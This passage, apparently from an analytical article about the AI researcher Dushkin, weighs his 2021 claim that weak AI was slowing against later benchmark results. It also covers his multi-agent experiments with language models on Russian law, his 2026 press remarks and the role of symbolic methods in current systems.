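He also argues that natural selection tuned the nervous systems of animals over trillions of individual lives, and he doubts that people will have enough computing power in the foreseeable future to find the connections for even the simplest personality. But training a network is a much more direct search, because each error is used to work out how to adjust the connections. Vinnik supports the argument by saying that existing networks have many orders of magnitude fewer neurons than the most primitive brains, and he puts an insect's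 at millions. That was already out of date when he wrote it, since GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 units each in their feed-forward parts alone, or about 4.7 million. The comparison is rough because, as Vinnik notes, a living neuron is far more complicated than an artificial one.

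## His forecasts and the arrival of large language models

No dated forecast of strong AI by Dushkin has come to light. In 2021 he wrote that research on weak AI was starting to slow down, and in 2026 he told a reporter that scientific and technical progress had "sharply accelerated". Research on weak AI can slow down while technology as a whole advances faster, so these statements don't show that he now expects strong AI any sooner than he did in 2021.

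### The slowdown claim

Dushkin made the 2021 claim in the abstract of his chapter on the architecture for strong AI, to justify the work. He wrote that research on weak AI was "starting to slow down due to the impossibility of solving general problems" and called this an indisputable fact. He added that governments asked for new technologies, including AGI, in most national AI strategies. He knew the strategies from co-writing a 16-page comparison of them in 2019, but a government's wish for AGI isn't evidence that research on weak AI was slowing.

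The claim that weak AI was slowing because it couldn't handle general problems implies that more research of the same kind would keep running into that obstacle, and that only a new kind of design would get past it. This is the closest Dushkin comes to a forecast in his work on strong AI, and it can now be checked against five years of results.

Some of the clearest results come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The relative gain is large partly because the starting point was so low, but a rise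 of almost 39 percentage points in thirteen months does not look like a slowdown.

The line of research that led from GPT-3 to today's agents was among those Dushkin expected to stall. His forecast was about weak AI, and in the same year he and Stepankov discussed GPT-3 as an impressive example of modern systems, which they considered narrow. This counts against the possible reply that his forecast didn't cover LLMs because they are too general to be weak AI.

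His reason for the slowdown is easier to defend. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff graded the output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

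The results of both tests can be correct, because a model can do most of a job and still miss the part that matters. A research group will mind this more than a client who needs a routine product. Dushkin could also argue that identifying the key findings takes a sense of what is relevant, which his definition of understanding requires and current models still partly lack. But this is a weakness in systems that are improving quickly. In 2021 he described a much more serious obstacle that was already slowing research.

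### His own work with language models

By 2025 Dushkin was studying LLMs. DMK Press published his 228-page book on generative AI that year, and in September he gave a conference talk on cost-efficient AI. The talk compared two ways of using LLMs in academic work, either splitting a job among a group of lightweight agents or giving all of it to one large model, a GPT-4o "monolith". The ten-page paper, which MEPhI lists under 2026, is in the proceedings, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2025*, edited by Samsonovich, Ramos and Liu (2026).

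Dushkin applied the same idea to law in an experiment that shows sharing the work can have drawbacks. In *Multi-agent Architectures Based on Large-scale Low-generation Language Models*, Dushkin, Podoprigora and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of organising lower-tier models. The simplest was a single "lawyer" agent, and the most elaborate added a dispatcher and a "jury". Each arrangement answered 25 questions on Russian family and civil law, at five levels of difficulty.

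Option 5 gave the best answers, averaging 6.44 points, while Option 1 was the most efficient, with a coefficient of 49.46. The complex arrangements gave only slightly better answers but used 10 to 15 times as many tokens as Option 1. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. If the coefficient is quality divided by cost, and cost is proportional to tokens, the complex arrangements would have coefficients of only about 3 to 5.

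The extra agents helped most with problematic situations and conflicts between laws, while simple arrangements were good enough for typical questions. Sending routine questions to one agent and using a jury only for hard cases therefore seems sensible, but the evidence is thin. If the 25 questions were spread evenly, each level had five, and a single answer that scored 9 instead of 4 would raise that level's average by a whole point.

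A second legal experiment compared single models. In *A comparative analysis of the performance of large, older-generation language models*, Dushkin, Podoprigora and colleagues (2025) gave 25 problems to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet. An automated examiner marked the answers out of ten. It was built on Claude 4.0 Sonnet, one of the models being tested, so it could have marked that model's answers too generously, although GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best averages.

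All seven models did worst on problems of medium difficulty, which required combining several legal norms. This is the most interesting result for Dushkin's older ideas, because a symbolic program can reliably combine legal norms once somebody has written them as explicit rules. A hybrid system might therefore do well on these problems, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Modules made of language models

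These experiments continue Dushkin's modular approach in one respect, since he still divides a job among specialised parts. He evidently sees a connection with his earlier work, because the first legal paper cites his hybrid design with Andronov and the second cites a paper he wrote in Russian on the architecture for strong AI.

The parts themselves have changed, however. The 2021 architecture left decisions to symbolic inference, whereas in the legal experiment the lawyer, the dispatcher and the jury are all language models. If the jury's job is to choose between answers, it does what the decision-making centre was supposed to do, but without explicit rules. The system is now divided by role rather than into neural and symbolic methods. This departs considerably from the hybrid approach, although a practical study of legal advice doesn't commit Dushkin to building strong AI in the same way.

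Other researchers have found that dividing work among agents sometimes helps. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, tested small agents with tools against larger single models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes a similar comparison, in which one agent coordinates a few specialists that communicate only in restricted ways. On tasks that rely heavily on tools, the small teams consistently outperformed the large single models. Collaboration may not be the reason, because a small model that can search the web may beat a large one that can't, even when it works alone.

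There is also evidence that the plan matters more than the number of agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), researchers took workflows for several agents and had one model play all the roles in turn. With the OneFlow workflow and the small model GPT-4o mini, the single agent matched the team's score on one of six benchmarks and beat it by at most 0.7 points on the other five. It was also much cheaper, because a single model can reuse its processed version of the earlier text at the next step, whereas separate agents have to process much of that text again.

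This saving is largest when all the agents are copies of the same model. The result is a reason not to assume that a team of similar LLM agents succeeds because of teamwork. It doesn't count against Dushkin's 2021 design, because a hybrid whose parts use different methods can't merge them so easily.

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares six workflows with a common controller on ten benchmarks, using 3,302 test items per configuration in each of three runs. According to its introduction, a workflow can improve accuracy on one benchmark but do worse across a wider range of tasks. Dushkin's small test of 25 legal questions therefore can't establish which arrangement is best for academic work, let alone for an agent that has to do everything people can.

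### Remarks to the press in 2026

Dushkin's recent comments for the general public are mostly about current products, robots and the people who build AI. In June he told the news site Gazeta.Ru, in remarks that RT repeated, that an AI agent, unlike a chatbot, works out a sequence of actions for a task, carries them out, analyses the feedback and corrects its plan. He also said that 55% of requests to such systems in 2025 were about personal matters and 30% about work.

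Unlike the usage figures, the description of agents has some bearing on strong AI. It closely resembles the cycle of perceiving, processing and acting that Dushkin and Stepankov gave their artificial agent. One difference is that somebody else sets the task, so an agent that only carries out requests would still lack the independent goal-setting that they considered necessary for AGI.

In his August remark about acceleration, Dushkin told the Vesti reporter Petrov that changes could happen within a few years and that the nearest ones would involve automating complex processes, particularly with robots. This is the only time frame he gives in these interviews, and it applies to automation. A factory could automate most of its complex processes with weak AI, so his forecast doesn't imply strong AI within a few years.

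In the same interview he said that robots will not replace people. He expects robots, especially humanoid ones, to work mainly where people can't survive or can survive only with great difficulty, such as Mars and perhaps Venus. He thinks societies that master these new means of production will pull ahead in science, and that innovation and everything else will follow.

This forecast about how people will use robots is hard to reconcile with his definition of strong AI. A machine that can do any cognitive task open to humans could do an accountant's work without a body. People might still prefer human accountants, or the machine might cost too much, but Dushkin's argument about hostile environments doesn't apply to office work. He may have been thinking of the robots that exist now.

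Dushkin used the phrase "magical thinking" in a September interview with Govorit Moskva. The Financial Times had reported growing psychological strain among people at leading AI companies and research centres who believed their work could seriously endanger society. Dushkin said companies should give their staff psychological support. He pointed out that people who label training data sometimes have to look at illegal images, which affects their mental health. But he called the "horror and nightmare" in some employees' heads a kind of magical thinking, and said that even an engineering education does not protect people from it.

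The station's headline applies the phrase to fear of AI in general, which goes further than his words. His narrower remark is a diagnosis of the employees and gives no reason to think they are wrong about the technology. Dushkin's own definition allows strong AI to surpass human intelligence, so he would need a separate argument to show that such a machine would be safe. He said that the state would do whatever national security required, but this doesn't explain how anyone would control the machine.

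### Progress without the hybrid design

Since 2021, language models have become far more general without the semantic memory and symbolic decision-making centre that Dushkin proposed. This counts against the view that general ability requires those parts, but doesn't completely refute it. The best systems still fail at some of the tasks in his definition, and those tasks might turn out to require the parts he proposed, though that argument weakens as the models learn to do more of them.

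Current systems are hybrids in a broad sense, as Dushkin could point out, because they run code and use proof checkers, which are symbolic programs that verify each step of a mathematical argument. But that sense also covers a chatbot with a calculator, so hardly anyone would disagree with him. His 2021 proposal was more specific, because it put symbolic inference in charge of decisions.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day, and OpenAI published both that month alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Lean check made the proof easier to trust, which is a real advantage of symbolic methods, but the models had already found the argument, and Lean played no part in choosing which ideas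 to try.

Proof checkers can also help during training, by rewarding a model for arguments that pass. Part of the model's skill then comes from a symbolic program, even if the model later works without one. This gives Dushkin a stronger reply than the calculator does, but it supports using symbolic methods in training and leaves open whether the finished agent needs them.

Some robotics research comes closer to Dushkin's plan. A language model proposes an action, and a symbolic planner or logical checker can reject it as unsafe or impossible before the robot moves. This gives the symbolic part more control than a calculator that the model can ignore. But the language model still proposes the action, whereas in Dushkin's design the decision-making centre does that too.
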